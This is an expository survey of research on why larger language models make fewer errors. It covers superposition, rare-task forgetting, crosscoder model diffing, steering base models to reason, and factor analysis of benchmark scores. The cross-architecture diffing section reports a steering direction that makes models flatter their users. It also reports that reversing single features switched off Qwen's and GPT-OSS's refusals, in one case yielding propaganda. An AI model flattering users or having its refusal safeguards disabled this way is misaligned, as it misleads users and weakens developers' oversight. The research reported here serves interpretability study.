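A vector of length 1 in a space of *m* dimensions has some overlap with each of the *m* perpendicular axes. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of these overlaps add up to 1, so their average is 1/*m*. Two directions chosen at random have the same mean squared overlap. In a model with a width of 1,000, two unrelated features therefore have a mean squared overlap of 0.001, and at a width of 2,000 it is 0.0005. If the error from interference is proportional to the squared overlap, doubling the width halves the error.

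Liu and colleagues trained small networks to compress up to 10,240 features into a much narrower layer and then reconstruct them. They controlled the strength of superposition by adjusting weight decay. When superposition was weak, a network kept the most frequent features and dropped the rest, so its loss depended on how often the dropped features came up, as in the quantization model. With strong superposition, a network kept all the features, with some overlap between them. Its loss then fell roughly as 1/*m*, where *m* is the width of the narrow layer. This held across very different distributions of feature frequency, except when the frequencies were extremely unequal. At the same width, networks with stronger superposition had lower loss.

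Liu and colleagues then turned to four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and examined the matrix that converts a model's final vector into scores for the tokens. This matrix has a row for every token, often more than 50,000, while each row has at most a few thousand numbers. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/*m*. The researchers also fitted the loss with the formula

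loss = *C*/*m*^*b* + constant

where the constant covers everything that does not depend on size, including the unpredictability of text. The theory predicts that *b* is 1, and the fit gave 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for Chinchilla, a family of models from DeepMind, imply 0.88 ± 0.06. In that family, doubling the width takes nearly six times as many parameters.

The match is good, but the measured overlaps come only from the model's last step. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude that these overlaps "do not identify the mechanism of loss scaling throughout the network". They want tests of whether interference predicts how loss changes when the width or the feature frequencies change. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the transformer layers must also contribute errors. They suggest that these errors fall at a similar rate,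 but they have no formula for them. They also note that developers of models above 70 billion parameters seem mainly to add layers rather than width.

The theory also concerns storing features, whereas a model has to compute new ones. According to results that Shi and colleagues review, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, *m*, if only a few are active at once. But for certain families of logical tasks, a network of fixed depth and precision can compute only about *m*²/log *m* new features. A model may therefore reach its limit on computing features long before it reaches its limit on storing them.

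### Rare tasks that small models forget

Small models often fail at tasks they could learn if they trained on nothing else. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, attribute this to competition between tasks during training. They begin with a common form of scaling law,

loss = floor + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the amount of data. Unlimited data removes the last term but not the middle one. If a large model trained on limited data already has a lower loss than the floor plus a small model's *A*/*N*^α, the small model can never catch up, however long it trains. Nobody can check whether the formula holds for unlimited data, so Huang and colleagues use it only to motivate their experiments.

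They first studied small networks that learned 32 artificial tasks at once. Each task has several features, and they proved that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility, which is the frequency of the task multiplied by the strength of the feature. Suppose there are only two tasks, one making up 95% of the data and the other 5%, and that the strengths of each task's features are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The utilities are then:

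| Feature | Common task | Rare task |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.950 | 0.050 |
| Second | 0.238 | 0.013 |
| Third | 0.106 | 0.006 |
| Fourth | 0.059 | 0.003 |
| Fifth | 0.038 | 0.002 |

A network trained on a common task and a rare one, with room for only four features, uses all four for the common task. A network with room for five learns the rare task's strongest feature before the common task's fifth. More data of the same kind would not help the smaller network learn the rare task, but making the rare task more frequent would.

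Huang and colleagues also examined how a small network loses what it learns about a rare task. They withheld the task for up to 1,280 training steps at a time, then supplied the missing examples all at once, so that the task's overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks briefly represented the task after each batch, but training on the common tasks soon overwrote it. Wide networks had already learned the common tasks so well that further training on them changed the weights only slightly. These networks kept some of what they had learned about the rare task and added to it with the next batch.

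To see whether this happens in language models, the researchers trained models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, using the design of the open OLMo models. They added examples of two invented tasks to the text, which treated 100 randomly chosen tokens as numbers. One task was to compare two of these numbers, and the other was to add them so that totals wrap around, as in modular addition. The tasks came in versions that appeared at different rates, from about once every ten batches to about a thousand times per batch. Larger models learned much rarer versions and also solved examples they had not seen, so they had not just memorised the answers. When the examples came in larger clumps with longer gaps between them, models learned the comparison task less well, even though the total number of examples was the same.

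The researchers also found part of how the models solve these tasks. For comparison, the successful models placed the 100 tokens in order along a single direction, and for addition, they used waves of different frequencies, like the circles in the small modular-addition network. Larger models developed these features sooner and more fully.

They then measured how closely the weight changes caused by ordinary text lined up with the change that would most improve comparison. A value of 0 means that the two are unrelated. In the neurons most involved in comparison, a model with 1 billion parameters had an average of almost exactly 0, with a spread of 0.02. A model with 20 million parameters had an average of 0.10, with a spread of 0.09. The small model's wider spread is better evidence of interference than its average, because it means that ordinary text kept pushing those neurons towards the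 task and away from it. A positive average alone would mean that ordinary text was helping the model learn the task.

This account is more complete than the other two theories, but it concerns two tasks that the researchers planted. They also did not test whether reducing the interference in a small model would let it learn the tasks. They see their account as complementary to explanations based on what small models can represent or how efficiently they use data.

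### Splitting neurons without adding weights

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, did intervene on interference, although in much simpler networks. They split each neuron in a trained network into two or more, dividing its input connections among the new neurons without overlap. They removed enough small weights to keep the total number of nonzero weights the same, then continued training.

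In one experiment, the network had to decide whether all four variables were true in any of eight groups. The original network, with eight neurons, was right 78.7% of the time. When the researchers split each neuron in two at random and trained the network further, accuracy was 88.7%. When they instead used their knowledge of the groups to keep each group's inputs together, it was 99.4%. The original network trained for just as long as the split networks.

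Random splitting works because it separates most features that interfered with each other. Two groups have eight inputs in total, and the chance that all eight end up in the same half of a neuron is 2 × (1/2)^8, or one in 128. A single group has only four inputs, so it is much more likely to stay together somewhere in the network.

Splitting also helped small networks recognise images, sometimes doubling their accuracy. The gains were largest in the narrowest networks and shrank as width increased, as we would expect if splitting works by reducing interference. Kong and colleagues compared these networks with others that had the same number of neurons and nonzero weights, but whose new neurons could share inputs. Those generally did worse, so extra neurons alone don't explain the improvement.

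Of the experiments on these theories, this one comes closest to adding what a weaker model lacks. The researchers reduced interference, and the network improved without more weights. But the network also needed further training, and the researchers did not try the method on transformers. The result shows that interference makes small networks less accurate, but not that it causes most of the difference between a small language model and a large one.

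### Where the theories disagree

Scaling exponents are little help in choosing between the theories. Michaud and colleagues report an exponent of 0.083 for parameters in Pythia, while Liu and colleagues use 0.35 for Chinchilla. Much of the difference probably comes from how the exponents were fitted, since 0.35 describes the loss after subtracting a constant and 0.083 seems to describe the total loss. The quantization model can match either exponent by using a different *a*. Liu and colleagues make a prediction that is easier to disprove, because their exponent of 1 for width follows from geometry and can't be adjusted so freely.

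Training speed is a better test. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. For example, if the exponent for parameters is 0.35, the model predicts 0.26 for steps. The rival Domino model, in which skills are learned one after another, predicts that the two exponents are equal, which seems closer to published results. But both models predict no improvement with size when the frequency of the *k*th most common skill is exactly proportional to 1/*k*, which is plainly wrong.

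The order of learning may not depend only on frequency either. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. In the quantization model, learning a skill depends on how many examples of it a language model has seen, but in their spacing experiments, Huang and colleagues found that the gaps between examples matter too.

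The theories also predict different things inside a small model that fails at a task. If the skill is missing, a probe should find no trace of it. If interference causes the failure, the probe should find noisy versions of the relevant features, and reducing the noise should restore the ability. If common tasks keep overwriting the rare one, traces of the skill should appear after each example of the rare task and then fade. Huang and colleagues saw this fading in their artificial networks, but nobody has compared these predictions across a broad range of natural tasks.

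Researchers would need to know which skills or features to look for before they could test whether internal changes explain why larger models make fewer errors. None of the theories lists these for a large model.

| Theory | Why small models make more errors | What researchers identified inside language models |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | They lack the rarer skills | Groups of similar predictions in a model with 19 million parameters |
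| Superposition | Their features overlap more | Overlaps between token vectors in models with up to 70 billion parameters |
| Capacity and retention | Common tasks crowd out rare ones | Features for two planted tasks in models with up to 4 billion parameters |

### What a lower loss leaves out

Even a correct theory of loss might not explain which abilities a model has, because loss is an average and rarely needed abilities barely affect it. In the quantization model, learning the *n*-th skill removes only about *a*/*n* of the remaining excess loss. With *a* = 0.1, the thousandth skill removes one part in 10,000. Two models could therefore have the same loss even if one is better at multiplication and the other at chess.

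Michaud and colleagues found that most tokens in ordinary text already have a loss near zero. The average loss mainly reflects a minority of tokens that models predict badly, and some may be unpredictable rather than difficult. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* also cites work that grouped examples and found sudden improvements that the average had hidden. Liu and colleagues suggest that two models with the same loss but different amounts of superposition might differ in how well they reason or respond to reinforcement learning.

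Researchers can also draw the wrong conclusion about a mechanism from a lower loss. Shi and colleagues describe a network with 50 neurons trained to apply a simple operation to each of 100 features. Its loss was lower than if it had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, so its makers concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Later researchers found that the task's design slightly mixed the features together, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

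### A physics of learning

Some researchers think a theory of learning can succeed without identifying individual skills or circuits. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, including Michaud, 2026) proposes a "learning mechanics" that predicts overall quantities such as loss. The approach is modeled on physics, where the gas laws relate pressure to temperature without tracking individual molecules. The researchers expect it to complement the study of circuits, which they compare to biology.

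One of this approach's successes so far concerns sharpness, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. Suppose the loss near a minimum is *sx*²/2, where *x* is the distance from the minimum and *s* is the sharpness. A training step of size η multiplies *x* by 1 − η*s*, so if *s* is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it. When networks train on all their data at every step, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. Researchers can now explain why it stops at that value without knowing what the network has learned.

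Theorists also worked out how the initial weights and the step size should change with a model's width, so developers can find a good step size on a small model and apply it to a much larger one.

Simon and colleagues also describe a common belief among theorists that a real network is a rough approximation to an infinitely large one, much as a weather forecast on a coarse grid is a rough solution to the equations of the atmosphere. On this view, a larger network makes fewer errors because it is a closer approximation, like a forecast on a finer grid. Nobody has yet made this idea precise or proved it. Simon and colleagues add that researchers still don't know why loss follows a power law, and that no theory can reliably predict the exponents in advance across realistic settings.

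*Interpretability through two lenses* argues similarly for general laws, pointing out that the search for features and circuits has produced millions of features that someone then has to interpret. A commenter objects that a single averaged quantity can't reveal a narrow failure, such as one triggered by a one-sentence rhyme. The objection also applies to narrow abilities, such as multiplication.

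Michaud and colleagues hoped that quanta would provide a level in between, where researchers could count and study skills without tracing every weight. The skills would connect the training process to the model's performance, much as statistical physics connects molecules to gases. That would require finding the quanta in a model much larger than the one with 19 million parameters.

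## What does comparing two models' internals directly show?

Model diffing looks for differences between two particular models, whereas theories of scaling describe models in general. Programmers do something similar when they list what changed between two versions of a program instead of rereading all of it. Barez and colleagues describe two kinds of difference: features or circuits that only one model has, and ones that both have but use differently.

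Most studies compare a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with a fine-tuned version, which developers have trained further, for example to hold conversations. Like two checkpoints from one training run, the two versions have matching neurons, so researchers can give them the same prompt, subtract one set of activations from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder on the difference. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) therefore expect it to change only a limited part of the model, which should make the change easier to understand than the whole model.

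Subtraction doesn't work for models of different sizes or designs, because their neurons don't match up in this way. The models may also split text into different tokens. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) notes that weights and activations are hard to compare across designs. Researchers can still compare such models by matching neurons that respond to the same inputs, as with Rosetta neurons, or by training a tool that translates both models' activations into one list of features.

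### How a crosscoder works

The crosscoder, a tool of the second type, is a sparse autoencoder that learns from two models at once. Anthropic's researchers introduced it in a preliminary note, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024).

Suppose A is a base model and B is its fine-tuned version. Researchers run the same text through both and record the activations at one layer. For each token, the crosscoder's encoder combines the two sets of activations into a single list of numbers, *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on. Each number shows how active one feature is on that token, and most are zero.

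The decoder then tries to recover the original activations from this list. Every feature *j* has two decoder vectors, *a*ⱼ for model A and *b*ⱼ for model B. Leaving out a constant, the reconstructions are:

A's activations ≈ sum of *f*ⱼ*a*ⱼ over all features

B's activations ≈ sum of *f*ⱼ*b*ⱼ over all features

In the original version, training reduces this loss, where |*a*ⱼ| is the length of the vector *a*ⱼ and λ sets the strength of the last term:

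loss = (error for A)² + (error for B)² + λ · sum of *f*ⱼ(|*a*ⱼ| + |*b*ⱼ|)

The first two terms penalize inaccurate reconstruction. The last, an L1 penalty, adds to the loss for every active feature, so the crosscoder learns to describe each token with only a few.

The lengths of the two decoder vectors indicate which model uses the feature. If a feature helps to reconstruct B but not A, then *b*ⱼ should be long and *a*ⱼ should shrink to nothing. Researchers express this as a score between 0 and 1:

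score = ½ · (1 + (|*b*ⱼ| − |*a*ⱼ|) / the larger of |*a*ⱼ| and |*b*ⱼ|)

If both vectors have length 2, the score is 0.5. If *a*ⱼ has length 1 and *b*ⱼ has length 2, the score is 0.75. If *a*ⱼ has length 0, the score is 1. Minder and colleagues treat a feature as specific to B if its score is above 0.9, specific to A if it is below 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6.

### Differences that were not there

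Minder and colleagues found two ways the L1 penalty can make a shared feature look specific to one model.

In the first, the penalty erases a feature from a model in which it is weak. If a feature is either off or active at *f* = 1, and its true strength in a model is *s*, then a decoder vector of length *d* adds (*s* − *d*)² + λ*d* to the loss. This is lowest when *d* = *s* − λ/2, or when *d* = 0 if *s* is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 1 in model B gets a vector of length 0.8. If the same feature has strength 0.15 in model A, its vector there has length 0 and its score is 1, so it looks new even though A has a weaker version of it.

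In the second, the crosscoder represents one shared concept as two features, one for each model. The penalty for a shared feature, *f*(|*a*| + |*b*|), equals the penalty for two separate ones, *f*|*a*| + *f*|*b*|, so the loss does not favor the correct description. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which the two features point in exactly the same direction but one is marked as specific to the base model and the other as specific to the chat model.

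To see how common these errors were, the researchers trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Google's small Gemma 2 2B model. It marked 3,176 features as specific to the chat model. For each one, they calculated how much of the base model's activations the feature could explain at its best-fitting strength. A truly new feature should explain almost nothing, but most of the 3,176 failed this check.

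To correct this, they replaced the L1 penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active features in each batch of text, about 100 per token in this experiment, and sets the rest to zero. The rule doesn't push a vector's length towards zero if the vector helps with reconstruction, and duplicate features take up some of the limited number of active places. With this rule, most of the features marked as specific to the chat model passed the check.

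The researchers also tested how much these features affect the chat model's predictions. They ranked the chat-specific features by score, added either the top or bottom half to the base model's middle-layer activations, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. At the beginning of a response, where the base and chat models differ most, adding the top half removed 50% of the difference in predictions, while adding the bottom half removed 6%. In the original crosscoder, higher-scoring features removed no more of the difference than lower-scoring ones.

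Many of the surviving features are easy to interpret. One responds when the user says something false, another to questions about the model's own experiences, and several are involved in refusing requests. About 40% respond mainly to the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. These features have more to do with how a chat assistant behaves than with what it can do.

The corrected crosscoder still misses much of the difference between the two models. Using all its features removed 78% of the difference at the beginning of a response but only 59% over the full response. Over the full response, the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct contained at least as much of the difference as the part it captured. Researchers also can't use it to distinguish features that fine-tuning created from features the base model already had but used in other situations, because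 both models share the same list of feature activations. Barez and colleagues add that fine-tuning can rotate a feature's direction, which makes an old feature look new. They advise researchers to treat every feature that appears exclusive to one model as a hypothesis.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests a method in which a language model describes in words how a base model differs from its fine-tuned version. The describing model learned only from the base model's activations, so it may describe the fine-tuned version's activations incorrectly.

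### Llama against Qwen

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) were the first to use a crosscoder on language models of different designs. They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. They also compared OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B with a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further.

An ordinary crosscoder favours shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models reduces the loss more than one that helps reconstruct only one. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues had also found that the features it marks as exclusive to one model tend to be active on a lot of text and respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divided the features in advance into those that could reconstruct only the first model,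 only the second, or both. On artificial data with known answers, this version found more of the exclusive concepts but also marked more shared concepts as exclusive.

They first checked that the shared features on the list connected the two models. They took a direction that makes Llama flatter its users, used those features to translate it into Qwen's activations, and found that the translated direction made Qwen flatter its users too.

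Most of the exclusive features the researchers report are political. Qwen has a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, and Llama has one for the belief that America is exceptional. Strengthening Qwen's feature made the model produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and reversing it made the model give a more truthful answer instead of refusing. The features had almost no effect when translated into the other model. In the second comparison, GPT-OSS-20B had a feature for calling itself ChatGPT and another for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text.

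The copyright feature shows how a difference in behaviour can look like a difference in ability. Reversing the feature stopped the model's refusals, but the model usually invented a text instead of reciting the real one. The refusals had hidden its inability to recite the text reliably.

None of these features explains why one model is more capable than another. This is partly because the researchers used automatic descriptions to pick out features that might be a safety concern, then tested those. They may have passed over features for mathematics or programming. But Jiralerspong and Bricken also say that most of the features marked as exclusive don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also vary between training runs. The feature for agreement with the Communist Party appeared in all five runs and the one for American exceptionalism in four, while features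 for narrower subjects such as Taiwan appeared in only two or three.

Finding a feature or neuron in only one model is weak evidence that the other model lacks the corresponding knowledge. Llama may contain as much knowledge of the Communist Party's positions as Qwen does, but represent it differently.

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared two designs under more controlled conditions. The researchers trained a small ordinary transformer and a small mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts, on the same billion tokens. Both models used the same number of parameters per token. The mixture of experts learned significantly fewer features that the other model lacked. Because the training data was identical, the difference must come from the design or from chance, but a count of features does not show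 which tasks either model does better.

Someone who only wants a list of differences between two models may be able to get it from their answers, which is cheaper than comparing their internals. In a method described by Barez and colleagues, a language model reads many pairs of answers from the two models and suggests how they differ. This method matched one based on sparse autoencoders in many respects and found more abstract differences. It also works on models whose weights are secret.

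### Steering a base model to reason

The best-studied capability gap is between a base model and a version of it trained to reason. A reasoning model writes out a long series of steps before it answers, and often checks its work or starts again. Developers train such models in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and receives a reward when its final answer is right. In distillation, it learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger model.

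Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild the reasoning model's ability inside the base model. They first sorted a reasoning model's sentences into types. To do this, they averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages, with only 5 to 15 features for each model. Each feature corresponded to a type of step, such as checking a result or doing a calculation.

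Next, they made a steering vector for each type of step. They ran the base model on text written by the reasoning model and found where the two models predicted different next tokens. They adjusted each vector so that adding it to the base model's activations at those places made the reasoning model's token more likely. They also trained a small network to set how strongly to apply each vector.

The researchers then combined the parts into a hybrid. The base model writes the answer while the reasoning model runs alongside it. When they agree on the next token, nothing happens. When they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine which type of step is due, and the base model receives the vector for that type. The share of the gap that the hybrid recovers is:

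share recovered = (hybrid's score − base model's score) / (reasoning model's score − base model's score)

They tested nine pairs of models on three sets of mathematics problems. On one of these, MATH500, the results were:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base (%) | Hybrid (%) | Reasoning (%) | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95% |
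| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Distillation | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 6% |
| R1-Distill 8B | Distillation | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1% |
| R1-Distill 14B | Distillation | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 18% |
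| R1-Distill 32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
| QwQ 32B | Both | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

Across all three sets of problems, the hybrids recovered an average of about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distilled models, but that figure matches their results only if QwQ is included. The four purely distilled models average about 8%.

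The three 32B models are the fairest to compare because they started from the same base model and reached similar scores. Steering recovered 60% of the gap for the model trained by reinforcement learning and about 15% for each of the other two. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use types of reasoning it already has, whereas distillation teaches it new ones.

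In the reinforcement-learning pairs, steering affected only about 5% to 12% of tokens, so the vectors could hardly have determined the answers. In two of these pairs, the researchers also replaced parts of the method with random ones. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap on two of the three problem sets. With randomly chosen types of step, it recovered only 20% to 28%. With random vectors, the hybrid did worse than the base model alone.

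However, the base model never reasons this well by itself. The reasoning model has to run the whole time to show where a different step is needed and which type it should be. The experiment therefore gives the base model only part of what it lacks. Knowing when to check a calculation may be a large part of being good at mathematics, and that knowledge stays in the reasoning model.

Steering also worked less well on larger models, which the 76% average doesn't show. On MATH500, it recovered most of the gap for the two smallest reinforcement-learning models but only 50% and 60% for the two largest. The 32B hybrid still scored 14 points below the reasoning model. The remaining gap must come from something these few vectors can't represent.

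The low figures for distillation are harder to interpret. Distilled models may have learned new types of reasoning, or the method may have failed to find the right vectors in the base model, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge. They studied mathematics almost exclusively, so the difference between the two kinds of training may not hold for other subjects.

### The same problems, two kinds of training

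The models in that experiment came from different developers and learned from different data. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) removed this complication by training the same base model on a set of mathematics problems in two ways, once by reinforcement learning and once by imitating worked solutions. They did this with each of two Qwen models.

Both kinds of training improved mathematics, but they had very different effects on other subjects. Qwen2.5-7B originally scored 77.6% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions. It scored 76.1% after reinforcement learning and only 30.1% after imitation. The researchers used a crosscoder and found that imitation had produced many features specific to the new model, and that some of the base model's features had disappeared. Reinforcement learning had produced few new features and had mostly changed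 how strongly the model used existing ones.

This fits Venhoff and colleagues' account, but Shi and colleagues used a crosscoder with the L1 penalty, which creates false differences between models. Minder and colleagues had found the same errors in models trained by reinforcement learning. Some of the features that seem to come from imitation may therefore be old ones that became stronger or weaker. This makes the counts unreliable, though the contrast between the two kinds of training could still hold because the same method produced both counts.

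Shi and colleagues then looked for the features behind the improvement outside mathematics. They took the questions that the base model got wrong and the model trained by reinforcement learning got right, and kept the features that were much more active in the trained model on all five sets of general questions. This left 50 features in the smaller Qwen model and 16 in the larger. When they switched these features off in the trained model, it failed on 14% to 46% of the questions it had got right. When they strengthened them in the base model, it correctly answered 12.5% to 56% of the questions it had got wrong.

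The second result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers scored the change only on questions the base model had already failed, so the score could only go up. The questions are multiple-choice, mostly with four options. A model that switched at random to one of the other three would be right a third of the time, and only one of the ten gains is far above that. To show that the features carry an ability, researchers would also have to score the questions the base model had got right, and compare the effect with that of strengthening random features.

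Other studies use crosscoders to look for narrower effects of this training. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) found features that make a reasoning model more likely to write "Wait", which it often does before reconsidering a step. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) traced a model's tool use after reinforcement learning to one feature. A tendency to write "Wait" or call a tool could greatly improve a model's scores even if everything it does afterwards relies on abilities it had before this training.

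### How much of the model changes

Researchers can also compare the weights themselves. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed only about 5% to 30% of a model's weights and left the rest effectively identical. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, changed far more.

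Another result suggests that the useful part of the change can be very simple. Venhoff and colleagues cite work in which researchers froze a base model's weights and trained only a "rank-1" adjustment to each weight matrix. A rank-1 adjustment is the product of one column and one row, so for a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix, which has 16 million weights, 8,000 numbers describe it. These adjustments recovered 73% to 90% of the reasoning model's performance.

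The two findings describe changes that are small in different ways. A rank-1 adjustment can alter all 16 million weights according to one simple pattern, while Mukherjee and colleagues found changes that affected few weights but followed no simple pattern. Both findings make it plausible that reinforcement learning mostly redirects what the base model can already do. But they don't prove it, because a small change in the weights could complete a circuit that was almost working and give the model an ability it never showed before.

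### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The usual way to test this by behaviour is to give the base model many attempts at each problem. If its chance of success on one attempt is *p*, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning might raise its success rate per attempt to 80% without teaching it anything it could not already do occasionally.

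*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with many attempts the base models caught up and often solved more problems. This suggests that the training makes good solutions more likely but also makes the model's answers less varied, so it misses some solutions it would otherwise have found.

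Studies of models' internals mostly suggest that fine-tuning mainly adjusts existing circuits instead of creating new capabilities. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) cites a growing body of work with this finding. Venhoff and colleagues cite a study in which training on a single well-chosen example clearly improved a model's reasoning, and one example can hardly teach a model much new skill.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from longer training. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia continued reinforcement learning for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, including mathematics, code and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had, and the gains were largest on tasks where the starting model was weakest. This suggests that reinforcement learning can add more than short training runs show, although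 the experiment did not start from a base model, since the starting model had already learned to reason by distillation.

Shi and colleagues' checkpoints suggest a possible reason. The features most specific to the imitation-trained model appeared early and stayed. In the model trained by reinforcement learning, the top 50 features changed almost completely from one checkpoint to the next and started to settle only near the end. A study that stops early might therefore miss features that take longer to form. The same crosscoder errors could affect these rankings, so this explanation is tentative.

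Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A base model that can check a calculation or try another approach, but rarely does either at the right moment, will fail most long problems. Training that teaches it when to take these steps adds no new type of step, but it lets the model solve problems it could not solve in practice before. To explain a capability gap, whether researchers can find what changed matters more than whether we call it new. Crosscoders are poorly suited to settling whether an ability is new, because they can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that the model uses at different times.

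### How these comparisons do on the four tests

| Comparison | Locate | Remove | Add | Predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | Partly | Not tested | Partly, using the chat model's later layers | No |
| Llama and Qwen | Yes, for some political attitudes | Yes, for those attitudes | No | No |
| Base and reasoning models, by steering | Partly | Not tested | Mostly for reinforcement learning, with the reasoning model's help | No |
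| Base and reasoning models, by crosscoder | Partly | Partly | Weak evidence | No |

The steering experiment is a rare case in which researchers improved the weaker model without training its weights. Unusually, they also measured the improvement as a share of the whole gap between the models, which shows how much is left unexplained. But they did not test whether suppressing the same types of step in the reasoning model would bring it down to the base model's level.

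None of these studies predicted a gap before it was measured. Venhoff and colleagues' method could be adapted to make a prediction in advance. Their steering vectors fitted the base model better in the pairs where steering later recovered more of the gap, so researchers could measure that fit in a new pair and forecast how much steering will recover before running the hybrid. Forecasting how much a base model will gain from reinforcement learning would be harder, because the method needs a finished reasoning model to supply the steps.

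## Is a model's intelligence one general ability or many separate skills?

Comparing two models can explain why one checks its calculations more often or refuses more requests. A larger aim is to explain intelligence itself, meaning what a system must compute to cope with a wide range of unfamiliar problems. The philosopher Grzankowski (2024) comes close to stating this aim in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*. He argues that "how processes are carried out matters when it comes to intelligence and understanding", so researchers should study what models represent and which algorithms they run. He does not fully define intelligence, and he calls his conclusion modest.

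If a strong model does well on many tasks because of one general ability, a single mechanism might explain much of its advantage over a weaker model. If it has thousands of unrelated skills instead, the explanation may be a long list of those skills, with no general intelligence beyond them.

### What test scores have in common

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and in 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain this. Language models show the same pattern. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at the University of Oxford, Kearns (2025) analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tests from BIG-Bench Hard. The average correlation between two tests was 0.64. Correlations were as high as 0.93, for two tests that involve looking up details in a list, and as low as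 0.11, for a test about sport and a logic puzzle about who is lying.

Factor analysis tries to reproduce such correlations with a few hidden quantities. For each test, it assumes that

score = *L*₁*f*₁ + *L*₂*f*₂ + … + error

where each *f* is the amount of some ability that a model has and each *L* is how strongly the test depends on that ability. When Kearns fitted the standard version, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests share. (Each test also has variation of its own, which this figure leaves out.) Earlier studies had found something similar. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models and found a factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. They named it "Artificial General Ability".

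Kearns argues that such factors mix a model's size with its ability. The software calculated the main factor from test scores alone, yet the factor rises with the number of parameters, and size accounts for 47% of its variation. Kearns therefore proposes a different analysis, which includes size as an influence on ability and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises, climbing slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off.

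This analysis yields three substantial capabilities instead of one. The first improves even in fairly small models and matters most for counting objects and reading simple formulas. The second appears in larger models and matters for recognising sarcasm and judging causes. The third appears mostly in the largest models and helps with tracking objects as they change places.

Kearns credits the result to the inclusion of size, but the thesis also contains an analysis that uses the S-shaped curve and leaves size out:

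| Assumptions | Largest factor | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, size left out | 72% | 16% | Not reported |
| S-shaped curve, size left out | 41% | 37% | 14% |
| S-shaped curve, size included | 41% | 36% | 14% |

The single factor splits up when the curve changes, and adding size to the analysis makes almost no difference after that. The three capabilities also correlate with size about as strongly as the single factor did. The thesis therefore gives good reason to doubt that the 72% figure measures anything fixed about language models, but weaker reason to think that size created the general factor.

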